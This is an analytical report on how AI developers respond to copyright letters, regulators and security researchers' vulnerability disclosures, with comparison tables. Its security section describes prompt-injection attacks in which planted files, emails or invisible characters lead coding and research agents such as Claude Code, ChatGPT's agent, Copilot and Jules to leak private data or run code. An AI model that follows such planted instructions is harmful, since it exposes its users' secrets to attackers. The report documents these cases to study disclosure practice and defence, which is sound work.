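### Why some studios got fast answers

The threat of a lawsuit became more credible in June 2025, when Disney and Universal became the first major studios to sue a generative AI company. Midjourney had received Disney's letter before then and did nothing. Character.AI, Google and ByteDance received theirs afterwards, and all at least promised something within two weeks. Four letters are too few to prove that the lawsuit changed how companies responded, but the order of events is consistent with that. In CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits" over Sora.

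Under American law, ignoring a demand letter can increase the damages a company has to pay. A court can normally award up to $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, which is easier to prove if the company continued after a warning. The number of pictures users make doesn't multiply the award, so a hundred works would cost Midjourney at most $15 million, far less than the $300 million the studios say it earned in 2024. The court order the studios want is probably a greater threat to Midjourney, because it would bar the company from offering its service without copyright filters.

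The studios' complaints also needed little investigation, since a moderator does not have to research who owns Elsa. An engineer can add her name to a prompt filter within minutes. A misspelled name can get past the filter, as the *Animal Crossing* example shows, but the filter blocks the obvious requests and is a measure the company can announce.

The hope of a licence gave some companies another reason to cooperate. Character.AI said it wanted partnerships, and OpenAI signed one with Disney ten weeks after it changed Sora's rules. But companies could respond without the prospect of a deal. ByteDance answered Disney within days, even though Disney had an exclusive agreement with OpenAI at the time. Iger's complaint about Google suggests that negotiations did not always help.

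A company could also benefit from the characters before it responded, even if it responded quickly. Sora reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, and in its first days users could freely make videos of many famous characters. According to Altman, OpenAI had discussed rights holders' concerns at length before the launch.

### An artist with a form

An illustrator usually has no famous character, no legal department and nothing that an AI company wants to license. In September 2023, Business Insider described a form OpenAI offered to artists who wanted their images left out of future training. Artists had to submit each image separately, with a description. Someone with thousands of drawings could spend weeks on it, and it would not change the models OpenAI had already trained.

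The next month, *Wired* reported on Meta's form for requests about personal data in AI training, which several artists had treated as a way to get their work removed. Bethany Berg, an artist in Colorado, received a standard reply saying that Meta could not process her request until she sent evidence that its AI had produced her personal information. She concluded that the form was a publicity stunt, and *Wired* could not find anyone who had used it successfully. Disney can produce that kind of evidence by entering "Yoda" as a prompt, but most artists' work is a tiny share of the training data, and copyright does not protect an artist's style even if a model imitates it.

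Registration is another obstacle. The artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Midjourney and two other companies in January 2023. That October the judge dismissed McKernan's and Ortiz's copyright claims because they had not registered their works with the Copyright Office. Disney and Universal, by contrast, attached lists of registration numbers to their complaint. An owner who registers too late also generally loses the right to the fixed damages that make a studio's letter worrying.

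An artist has roughly the same rights as a studio when a close copy of a particular painting is at a public web address, because any copyright owner can send a DMCA notice. Without figures from the developers, nobody can tell how often artists do this or how often it works. Altman took three days to promise the studios new controls over Sora. In May 2024, OpenAI had promised to build a tool by 2025 that would let creators say how AI may use their work, but it missed that deadline.

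### The record on the common measure

| Notice | First reply | First measure | Confirmed remedy | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disney to Midjourney, 11 December 2024 | same day, according to Disney; none, according to Midjourney | none by August 2025 | blank | 1, no action |
| Disney to Character.AI, 18 September 2025 | within 12 days | within 12 days | blank | 3, narrow fix |
| MPA to OpenAI, 6 October 2025 | unknown | already promised; filters within days | blank | 3, narrow fix |
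| Disney to Google, 10 December 2025 | within days, through the press | 2 days | blank | 3, narrow fix |
| Disney to ByteDance, 13 February 2026 | 2 days, through the press | unknown | blank | 2, acknowledgement |

Midjourney would rise to the second level if Disney's account of the December message is right. OpenAI's score covers Sora while it was running, since closing the app would stop the videos however good its filters were. ByteDance would reach the third level if it showed that its promised safeguards had blocked the characters. Google could reach the fourth level only by changing how it trains its models as well as what they generate, because Disney's letter covered both.

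## Security researchers report vulnerabilities

Artists who wanted their work kept out of AI training had to use whatever form the company had designed, but security researchers have a procedure that they and software companies developed long before chatbots. Its customs determine who receives a report, how long the company has to fix the flaw and when the finder may publish it. The largest AI developers follow these customs for ordinary security flaws, but they often disagree with researchers about which model failures count as security flaws.

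### How coordinated disclosure works

If a researcher publishes a vulnerability immediately, attackers learn of it along with users, but if the researcher tells only the company, a repair may take years. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise. The company gets a limited period to repair the flaw in private, and the prospect of publication gives it a reason to act.

Researchers usually give companies 90 days to fix a flaw, a limit that Google's Project Zero made popular, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Project Zero looks for flaws in widely used software. Since 2021, it has given companies up to 90 days to produce a fix, plus 30 days for users to install it, writes Silvanovich (2026) in *Policy and Disclosure*. Other researchers can choose a different period, and some wait much longer if a company is making progress.

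Many companies also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports. Its rules list the products and kinds of flaw that are "in scope", meaning the company will consider reports about them. Triage staff, who may work for a bounty platform such as HackerOne, read each report, try to reproduce the flaw, remove duplicates and pass the rest to engineers. Most researchers have no other way to escalate a report, so one that triage staff mark as out of scope normally goes no further.

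A confirmed vulnerability often receives a CVE identifier, a number in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. Large software companies can issue these numbers for their own products. The flaw usually also gets a severity score out of 10, though experts can disagree about the score. Microsoft gave a flaw in its Copilot assistant 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). That flaw's catalogue entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, has a tag for services that run only on the company's own computers. Customers have nothing to install when Microsoft repairs such a service, so the entry is useful to them mainly as a public record that the flaw existed.

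### What 264 companies agree to look at

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They took the companies from lists that Gartner, a market research firm, keeps for nine AI categories. They searched each company's website, the main bounty platforms and "security.txt", a standard file in which a website names its security contact.

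The researchers found 168 policies and divided each into as many as 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and promised response times. They then took 422 passages from the policies that mentioned AI and classified them by theme. Two of the researchers independently classified the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also used archived copies to trace 205 changes to policies since 2018, and compared the policies with 320 reported AI incidents and 260 academic papers.

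No reporting channel was found for 96 of the companies (36%). Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the rest gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) had a policy that mentioned AI. Among companies that provide the underlying models, 48% had a policy that mentioned AI and only 8% lacked a channel.

Of the policies that mentioned AI, 65% included a commitment on response times, compared with 31% of the others. The policies that mentioned AI were also more complete in almost every other way, including legal protection for researchers. These differences probably have more to do with the companies than with AI, because a company with an experienced security team is more likely both to promise a response time and to have thought about its chatbot.

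The companies mostly accept reports of AI flaws that resemble older security flaws. The counts below cover policies that expressly include or exclude each type of flaw. Prompt injection means planting text that a model reads and follows as if its user had written it. Model extraction means copying a model by querying it. Jailbreaking means prompting a model to break its rules.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
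|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These numbers are small, and that share would double if one company changed its mind about hallucinations. But the order makes sense. A company can test whether a stranger can open a customer's files, and it loses valuable property if someone copies its model. It has much more trouble deciding whether a false sentence is a defect it can repair. Brian Hood's complaint that ChatGPT called him a criminal would fall in the bottom row of the table, and most complaints about Grok's images would fall in the fourth row.

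Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" companies tell researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively invite such reports and explain what they want. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, add AI to their existing lists with little explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI, exclude AI problems from the bounty and provide a separate form or address for reporting them without a reward.

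The largest group is the 115 "silent" companies, which accept reports under policies that do not address AI. The other 103 are labelled "restrictive", but only seven of them expressly refuse AI reports. The researchers could find no reporting channel for the remaining 96.

Only 33 bug bounty programs published what they pay for AI flaws. Twenty of them paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

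Piao and colleagues examined only the companies' policies. They did not send any reports or time any replies, so their figures cannot show whether a company that promises an answer in five days gives one. A company can also respond to reports of AI flaws even if its policy does not mention AI. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had such a policy but had repaired a prompt injection flaw.

Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of publicly reported incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. The 41% figure is probably inflated because the incident database relies heavily on news coverage. Even so, the best-organised way to report a problem to an AI company is closed to most of the complaints the public is likely to have. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track these complaints through a dedicated safety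 channel, though they don't argue that bounties should cover them.

### Repairs in days and in months

Published timelines record how companies responded to particular reports, which their policies cannot show. The researcher who found the vulnerability usually writes the timeline and may leave things out if they have a grievance or a product to sell, but the dates are specific enough for the company to dispute.

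Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, published the largest single set of reports in August 2025. *Wrap Up*, on his blog Embrace The Red, lists 29 posts covering products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, GitHub and several smaller makers of coding agents. Willison notes in *The Summer of Johann* that companies had fixed some of the flaws but in "an alarming number of cases" had not done so within the 90 or 120 days Rehberger gave them.

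Anthropic made one of the quick repairs. Text planted in a file could lead Claude Code, its coding assistant, to send secrets from a programmer's computer to an outsider without asking for approval. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic soon rated it 7.1, or high severity. On 6 June, 11 days later, Anthropic reported that the flaw was fixed, and it received a CVE identifier. Rehberger had pointed to a short list of commands that the program ran without asking permission and proposed removing the dangerous ones, so the engineers did not have to work out how to stop the model from being fooled.

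OpenAI was similarly quick to respond to a flaw that did not expose other customers' data. On 4 August 2025, the security company Aurascape reported a way to misuse the temporary computer that ChatGPT's agent mode works on. OpenAI confirmed the problem that day and patched it within two weeks, according to Aurascape's press release in The Answer Detroit, *Aurascape Aura Labs Identifies and Reports ChatGPT Agent Mode Vulnerability*.

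A more serious vulnerability, called ShadowLeak, took OpenAI longer. An email with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT's research agent send private information from a user's inbox to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* records that researchers reported it in June 2025 and that OpenAI fixed it in early August but did not acknowledge it as resolved until September. For about a month, the researchers may not have known whether it had been fixed.

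Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider use an email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose private data from a company's files, without anyone at the company clicking on anything. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that the startup Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and contacted Microsoft's security response centre. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then discovered further problems in May. Aim published its findings on 11 June, once the repair was complete.

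Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said five months was "on the (very) high side" for fixing such a flaw. He said the problem was new and it took time to bring in the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about it. If he is right, much of the delay occurred within the escalation channel. A well-staffed security office received the report at once but had to find out who could repair a flaw of this kind.

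Aim let the 90 days pass because it wanted the flaw fully fixed before others learned of it. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, concludes that waiting "prevented harm". Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaw. This supports the claim but doesn't prove it, because a successful attack might have left few traces.

### Google and the invisible text

Computers can store characters that do not appear on a screen, and some models read them as instructions. Rehberger reported this weakness in Google's Gemini models on 22 February 2024, and Google accepted it as a valid bug. In May 2025 he reported that it also affected Jules, a Google agent that writes code. In his test, Jules added and ran code in response to the hidden text. By 15 August, almost 18 months after the first report, he saw no sign of a fix, according to Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*.

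A month later the security company FireTail reported the same weakness in Gemini. Cyber Security News dates the report to 18 September 2025 and says Google answered "no action". BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that Google considered the attack one that "can only result in social engineering". Social engineering means tricking a person, for example with a fraudulent email, and companies commonly leave users to guard against it.

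That reason is weak here because even a careful reader who would spot a suspicious email cannot see text that the screen does not show. Jules had also followed the hidden instructions without anyone being tricked, since it approved its own plan. FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to strip the characters out, so a remedy existed. Google may have judged that attackers would switch to visible text, and some of them probably would. Its earlier acceptance of Rehberger's report is harder to reconcile with the refusal, and suggests that two groups of staff applied different rules.

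Google repairs AI flaws that it recognises as security problems. Pillar Security reported on 6 January 2026 that Antigravity, Google's programming tool, could run an attacker's code even in its most secure setting. Google patched the flaw on 28 February, 53 days later, and paid a bounty, according to CyberScoop. Fixing a leak of corporate data from Gemini Enterprise took longer, from June to November 2025, SC Media reports.

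### A refusal that lasted five days

On 25 October 2025, Rehberger reported to Anthropic that a malicious document could make Claude send a user's private data to an attacker's account. Triage staff closed the report an hour later. They told him the issue was explicitly out of scope because it concerned "model safety", according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*.

Rehberger disagreed and published his findings without the exact text of the attack. He argued, "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." Claude's default settings let it contact a few approved addresses, and an attacker could receive the data through one of them. Rehberger proposed that Anthropic restrict Claude to the logged-in user's account.

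On 30 October, Anthropic told him that flaws of this kind were in scope after all and blamed a "process hiccup". SecurityWeek confirms that Anthropic reversed its position after he had published. Publication may have brought the report to someone with more authority than the person who had closed it, but Anthropic could also have caught the error in a routine check.

The problem continued after the report was accepted. In January 2026 another group, Prompt Armor, extracted files from Claude Cowork, a newer Anthropic product, through the same approved address (Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*). Rehberger's proposed restriction would presumably have blocked this too if Anthropic had applied it to every product.

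### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common way to connect AI systems to databases, messaging programs and other software. Many other companies now build on it. In November 2025 the security company OX Security found that products using Anthropic's MCP toolkits could let an outsider run commands on the computers that host them.

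OX repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the toolkits. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected". Anthropic maintained that the design was a secure default and that developers were responsible for checking what they passed to it. When OX said it planned to publish, Anthropic did not object. Assured (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its security guidance to tell developers to take care with this feature, but did not change the protocol.

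Anthropic has a legitimate argument. The feature exists to start other programs on a computer, so starting one is not in itself a fault. The danger comes when a developer lets strangers choose which program to start. Most programming languages include functions that are just as dangerous when used carelessly.

OX responds that many developers made the same mistake. It sent more than 30 reports to separate projects, and it lists CVE entries for ten products, only three of which had a patch when OX published. The affected software included IBM's LangFlow. If this many competent teams misread a default, the default is probably a poor one, whoever is formally responsible. OX proposed that Anthropic's toolkits accept only approved commands, a change that would reach every product built on them.

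The size of the danger is less certain. Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim* repeats OX's figures of 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. The larger figure is an upper estimate, and OX sells protection against the flaw. OX also ran commands on six live commercial platforms, which is much better evidence that the flaw could be exploited in practice.

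### Expected behaviour, careless users and flaws without a cure

In the policies that Piao and colleagues read, companies gave several reasons for excluding AI reports. Eight said that researchers had not demonstrated enough impact, seven said that the model was behaving as expected, and five said that nobody could reproduce the fault reliably.

A company that calls a behaviour "expected" may mean that it wants the behaviour, as Anthropic wants MCP to start programs, or that it tolerates behaviour it doesn't want, as Google does when Gemini obeys invisible text. By using the same word for both, a company avoids saying whether it would remove the behaviour if it could.

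Asking users to take responsibility works best when they can see the danger. Anthropic's documentation advised people to monitor Claude while it used the network and stop it if it did something unexpected with their data. Rehberger objected that many would assume the default setting was safe. Having to watch an agent closely also removes much of the benefit of using one. Google excludes jailbreaks because they affect only "a user's own session". That is fair when someone gets Gemini to write a rude poem, but not when the output harms other people, such as the women Grok undressed in images.

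The most serious reason is that nobody knows how to fix the underlying fault. OpenAI told researchers that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate flaws that it can fix directly, and Google concedes in its policy that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Gruss, who found EchoLeak, largely agrees. He attributes the flaw to agents processing trusted instructions and untrusted material together, and expects a lasting fix to require a new design.

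But a developer can often block the route by which a fooled model does damage, even if the model can still be fooled. It can remove commands from the list an agent may run, strip out invisible characters or restrict an agent to its user's own account. The lack of a complete cure therefore justifies excluding jailbreaks from a bounty that pays for each new example, but not closing a report that identifies a specific route and proposes a way to block it.

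### More reports than anyone can read

AI has made it much easier to find flaws in all kinds of software, and even easier to report flaws that do not exist. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026) estimates that good and bad reports have both increased tenfold because sending one now takes almost no effort. Ellis founded the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd and defends triage staff against researchers who blame them for delays.

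A tenfold rise in reports is very damaging even if their average quality stays the same. Suppose a team can check 100 reports a week and used to receive 100, 20 of which described real flaws. It now receives 1,000 a week, 200 of which describe real flaws. The team still checks 100 and finds about 20 real flaws, while reports of the other 180 join the queue with the false ones. After four weeks, 3,600 reports are waiting. If the staff take them in order, the next one to arrive will wait 36 weeks before anyone reads it.

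A team in that position has to skim, which leads to mistakes like closing Rehberger's report after an hour, although nothing shows that overload caused that one. Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, describes a serious flaw lost among machine-written reports at Apple. Garland (2026) reports in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* that Google froze its bounty for open-source software. HWSW's *Az AI slop teljesen felborítja a bug bounty gazdaságtanát*, a Hungarian report on the same programme, states that the cost of finding flaws has collapsed but the cost of checking a false report has not.

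Some researchers think maintainers exaggerate the problem of AI-assisted reports. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, part of a mailing-list debate, Bachmeyer (2026) quotes a participant who had sent a dozen reports to OpenStack, a large open-source project, and had not heard that any were invalid or duplicates. One sender's good results are weak evidence about reports in general, but they are a reason not to reject a report merely because AI helped produce it. Two of the companies in the study by Piao and colleagues ask researchers to disclose AI help, which at least lets staff decide how closely to check a report.

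The number of real flaws has grown too. The Stack reports that Microsoft released a record 620 patches in its July 2026 update and 421 in August, and that Oracle patched 1,449 catalogued flaws in a single day. In an article summarised in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026), Melissa Hathaway calls for investment in automated repair so that fixes can keep up with discoveries.

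### The end of the 90-day custom

Keeping a flaw secret for ninety days helps only if nobody else finds it in that time. The security analyst Himanshu Anand, whose argument The Decoder summarises, thinks this is no longer a safe assumption. In April 2026 he reported a flaw that let people buy from an online shop without paying, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. With so many reports, it is likely that others had also found the flaw and not reported it.

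The period after a patch is released has also become more dangerous. Attackers can compare the program before and after the patch to work out what it fixed. Anand did this with a language model and had a working attack in 30 minutes, which used to take experts days. In another case, a researcher agreed with the makers of Linux systems to keep a flaw secret for five days, but others who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it within hours.

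Google's Project Zero announced a new disclosure policy on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich explains that the team now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year, and can no longer negotiate extensions with each company. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* that the team will publish flaws at the 90-day deadline whether or not a fix exists. Arghire (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* that the deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

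Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's own disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the change because someone else is now more likely to find the same flaw. The new periods take effect on 1 January 2027 and cover flaws that Anthropic reports to other organisations. Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide* points out that they do not apply to reports that outsiders send Anthropic about Claude.

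AI developers would have struggled to meet a 30-day deadline themselves. Anthropic fixed Claude Code and OpenAI fixed agent mode within 30 days, but the fixes for ShadowLeak, Antigravity, Gemini Enterprise and EchoLeak all took longer. Such a deadline may also lead companies to rush out fixes that don't work, like Microsoft's failed attempt in April 2025.

The case for shorter deadlines is somewhat weaker for chatbots than for other software. When Microsoft fixes Copilot on its own servers, every customer gets the fix at once and attackers have no patch to reverse-engineer. But independent discovery is just as much of a problem. FireTail found the weakness that Rehberger had reported to Google months earlier, and Prompt Armor used the attack route that he had reported to Anthropic, also months earlier.

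### The record on the common measure

| Notice | First reply | First measure | Confirmed remedy | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger to Google on invisible text, 22 February 2024 | accepted, date unpublished | none by 15 August 2025 | blank | 2, acknowledgement |
| Aim to Microsoft on EchoLeak, early 2025 | unknown | about 3 months | blank | 4, general fix |
| Rehberger to Anthropic on Claude Code, 26 May 2025 | within 11 days | within 11 days | blank | 4, general fix |
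| ShadowLeak's finders to OpenAI, June 2025 | unknown | 5 to 10 weeks | blank | at least 3, narrow fix |
| FireTail to Google on invisible text, 18 September 2025 | refusal, date unpublished | none known | blank | 2, acknowledgement |
| Rehberger to Anthropic on data theft, 25 October 2025 | 1 hour | unknown | blank | 2, acknowledgement |
| OX to Anthropic on MCP, from November 2025 | refusal, date unpublished | none to the protocol | blank | 2, acknowledgement |

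Microsoft's first measure is the failed attempt, but its score is for the later repair. The third column of times is blank because none of the researchers describes testing the finished repair, although Aim very likely did so before publishing. OpenAI has not said how it stopped ShadowLeak, so its fix may deserve a higher level. Anthropic's new guidance for MCP developers does not count as a measure because it changed no software.

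## The responses compared

The security researchers could not fine the companies they wrote to, but Anthropic and Microsoft repaired two of the reported flaws more completely than X repaired Grok, even though X faced a possible fine. The sender's legal power therefore explains only some of the differences between responses.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, describes how the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone. It held more than a million records, including users' chats. DeepSeek had no security contact, so Wiz sent mass emails and guessed the addresses of LinkedIn profiles. DeepSeek never replied, but it locked the database within about half an hour.

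The other notice was a test of OpenAI's reporting form for EU users. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin got ChatGPT to write fictional suicide notes and very low-calorie diet plans. On 17 September 2025 they reported the 20 most harmful answers separately. OpenAI replied once in two weeks, on the seventh day. It did not identify the report it was answering or mention any change to ChatGPT.

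Under "legal force" in the table, "order" means the developer had to obey or risk a fine. "Powers" means the sender could impose an order or a fine but had not done so, and "claim" means the sender would have to persuade a court or a regulator. "Gaps found" means outsiders could still produce the behaviour after the developer acted.

| Sender and developer | Legal force | Acknowledged | First measure | Substance | Outside confirmation |
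|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garante to OpenAI, 2023 | order | 1 day | 1 day | narrow fix | notices and forms only |
| Garante to DeepSeek, 2025 | powers | within 2 days | 1 day, if DeepSeek withdrew the app | reply only | no fix |
| India's IT ministry to X, 2026 | powers | within 5 days | 5 to 6 days | narrow fix | gaps found |
| Ofcom to X on Grok, 2026 | powers | within 4 days | 3 to 4 days | narrow fix | gaps found |
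| Ofcom to X on age gates | powers | unknown | "immediate" | general fix | unknown |
| ICO to Anthropic | powers | unknown | by October 2026 | narrow fix | unknown |
| ICO to Apple | powers | unknown | promised | reply only | no fix |
| 28 attorneys general to Meta, May 2025 | claim | unknown | within 78 days | general fix | unknown |
| 44 attorneys general to Meta, August 2025 | claim | none requested | 4 days | general fix | unknown |
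| 44 attorneys general to Character.AI, August 2025 | claim | none requested | 65 days | general fix | unknown |
| 42 attorneys general to OpenAI, December 2025 | claim | unknown | 42 days | narrow fix | unknown |
| Doe's lawyers to OpenAI, 2026 | claim | within 1 day | same day | narrow fix | unknown |
| Hood to OpenAI, 2023 | claim | unknown | within 28 days | narrow fix | unknown |
| Starbuck to Meta, 2024 | claim | 3 days | 18 days | narrow fix | gaps found |
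| noyb to OpenAI for Holmen, 2025 | claim | within days | none after the complaint | reply only | stopped earlier |
| Starbuck to Google, 2025 | claim | yes, date unknown | none known | reply only | no fix |
| Disney to Midjourney, 2024 | claim | disputed | none by August 2025 | no action | no fix |
| Disney to Character.AI, 2025 | claim | within 12 days | within 12 days | narrow fix | unknown |
| Disney to Google, 2025 | claim | within days | 2 days | narrow fix | unknown |
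| Disney to ByteDance, 2026 | claim | 2 days | unknown | reply only | unknown |
| Doe to OpenAI, 2025 | none | 1 day | 146 days | narrow fix | unknown |
| Canadian ministers to OpenAI, 2026 | none | 2 days | unknown | at least a reply | unknown |
| Starbuck to Google, 2023 | none | same day | unknown | reply only | unknown |
| Senator Blackburn to Google, 2025 | none | within 2 days | within 2 days | narrow fix | unknown |
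| Motion Picture Association to OpenAI, 2025 | none | unknown | already promised | narrow fix | gaps found |
| Rehberger to Google, 2024 | none | yes, date unknown | none by August 2025 | reply only | no fix |
| FireTail to Google, 2025 | none | refusal, date unknown | none known | reply only | no fix |
| Aim to Microsoft, 2025 | none | unknown | about 3 months | general fix | unknown |
| Rehberger to Anthropic on Claude Code, 2025 | none | within 11 days | within 11 days | general fix | unknown |
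| ShadowLeak's finders to OpenAI, 2025 | none | unknown | 5 to 10 weeks | at least a narrow fix | unknown |
| Rehberger to Anthropic on data theft, 2025 | none | 1 hour | unknown | reply only | gaps found |
| OX to Anthropic, 2025 | none | refusal, date unknown | none to the protocol | reply only | no fix |
| Wiz to DeepSeek, 2025 | none | never | about 30 minutes | general fix | yes |
| CCDH to OpenAI, 20 reports, 2025 | disputed | 1 of 20, after 7 days | unknown | one reply | unknown |

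Some rows share a response, so there are fewer than 34 independent cases. Meta's changes for teenagers, X's restrictions on Grok and OpenAI's suspension of Doe's stalker each appear twice. DeepSeek's database is the only case in which outsiders confirmed a complete fix after the notice.

### A binding deadline

Deadlines explain the timing of replies fairly well. According to Ofcom (2026), X and xAI both answered it in time, xAI on the last day. OpenAI returned to Italy two days before most of the Garante's conditions fell due. Even a deadline without legal force can affect when a company replies, since Meta's lawyer answered Starbuck on the last of the three days Starbuck had allowed.

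Makers of ordinary software also tend to use most of the time they get. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports on to software makers, allows 120 days for a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of the initiative's advisories, *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in vulnerability research, found that the median time to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. These medians exclude flaws that nobody fixed. For Google's Chrome browser, the 2026 median was 36 to 45 days, so at least one large company can work much faster.

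Ignoring a binding request can also lead to a fine. Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £30,000 for not answering one, far less than the £700,000 the same company paid for having no age checks.

DeepSeek fits this explanation badly. It answered the Garante well within the 20 days but provided none of the information the regulator wanted. No company publicly replied to the attorneys general by their January deadline. X met Ofcom's deadline but made only a narrow fix. Similarly, Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* reports that X had become quicker at reviewing posts users flagged as hate or terrorism, but that Ofcom still doubted how effectively X removed illegal content.

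Compliance with legal duties that have no fixed deadline is mixed too. KPMG, an accounting firm that compared audits under the DSA, found that content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions, especially the duties on internal complaints and trusted flaggers.

### Expected financial loss

OpenAI changed its service when it stood to lose the Italian market, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors while several families were suing it. But Midjourney ignored Disney, Google made no known change after hearing from Starbuck's lawyers, and DeepSeek gave up its Italian users. Developers made at least a narrow fix in nine of the 13 rows with a legal claim and in seven of the 13 with no legal force, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

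Doe's two notices are a better test, because they concerned the same man, account and company, and OpenAI acted only after her lawyers' letter. Fear of a lawsuit could explain this, but so could the more alarming facts the lawyers had to report. By April, the man had faced felony charges and a court had ordered his release.

Nobody outside a company knows how much money it expected to lose, because that depends on its private estimates of how likely it is to be sued, to lose the case and to pay. Almost any response can therefore be explained afterwards by assuming suitable estimates.

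### Publicity

Meta deleted its rules on romantic chats with children after Reuters asked about them, and Anthropic reversed its refusal of Rehberger's report soon after he published. But X left Grok's image editing open through almost a week of bad press, and Anthropic did not change its protocol when OX published.

Most of the disputes were public or soon became public, so few private ones are available for comparison. The best of these are the security reports. Before the finders published anything, Anthropic repaired Claude Code, Microsoft repaired Copilot, and DeepSeek closed its database. The prospect of publication may have hurried Microsoft, but it can hardly explain why DeepSeek acted within half an hour.

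### An easy fix

How easy a problem was to fix explains how thorough the fix was better than it explains whether the developer acted at all. The table lists seven general fixes, but Meta's appears twice, so there are six. Four repaired a specific technical fault in X's age gates, Claude Code, Copilot and DeepSeek's database. The other two, at Meta and Character.AI, took a feature away from teenagers. No developer is known to have stopped a whole class of harmful answers or images after a notice while leaving the feature available to the same users.

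Developers made many easy fixes late or not at all. OpenAI could have suspended the account of Doe's stalker in minutes. Midjourney already blocked prompts for nudity and could have blocked prompts for Disney's characters too. Google decided to leave Gemini vulnerable to invisible text that rival chatbots appeared to strip out, whereas the other two companies had not decided to act.

### The sender's standing

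Blackburn got a model withdrawn within two days, while Starbuck's complaints to the same company had no known effect. CCDH, posing as a teenager, received one reply to 20 reports, and Wiz had no address to write to. Hood, a rural mayor, apparently got his filter, but Disney got nothing from Midjourney.

The effect of the sender's standing is also hard to separate from the effects of publicity and the threat of a lawsuit, and CCDH's test had no comparison group. If a senator had also sent the same 20 reports through the same form, the difference in replies would have measured the effect of standing directly.

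Luck probably matters as well. Google accepted Rehberger's report about invisible text and refused FireTail's report of the same weakness.

### Why these cases mislead

Lawsuits make ignored notices public. Doe's email of November 2025 became known because she sued, and if OpenAI had closed the account that week, probably nobody would have heard of it. Suppose a developer properly handles 9,500 of 10,000 notices. If one in 100 of the ignored senders sues and one in 10,000 of the satisfied ones talks to a reporter, the public learns of five failures and about one success.

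Good responses also leave little public record. ThreatCluster describes a way to hijack coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub and steal access keys. Anthropic paid the finders $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500, but none of them issued a CVE number or a public advisory. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that most channels for reporting jailbreaks require overly broad non-disclosure agreements. Regulators' files are often not public either, including X's reply to Ofcom.

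Other gaps make developers look better than they are. Some people never send a notice, and others give up after one. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that many researchers who study AI flaws did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. The security reports in the table also came from specialists who documented them carefully. In ordinary software, according to *SoK*, maintainers fixed the problem in only 5 to 26% of the reports that finders sent in bulk. The true share of ignored notices could therefore be higher or lower than in the table.

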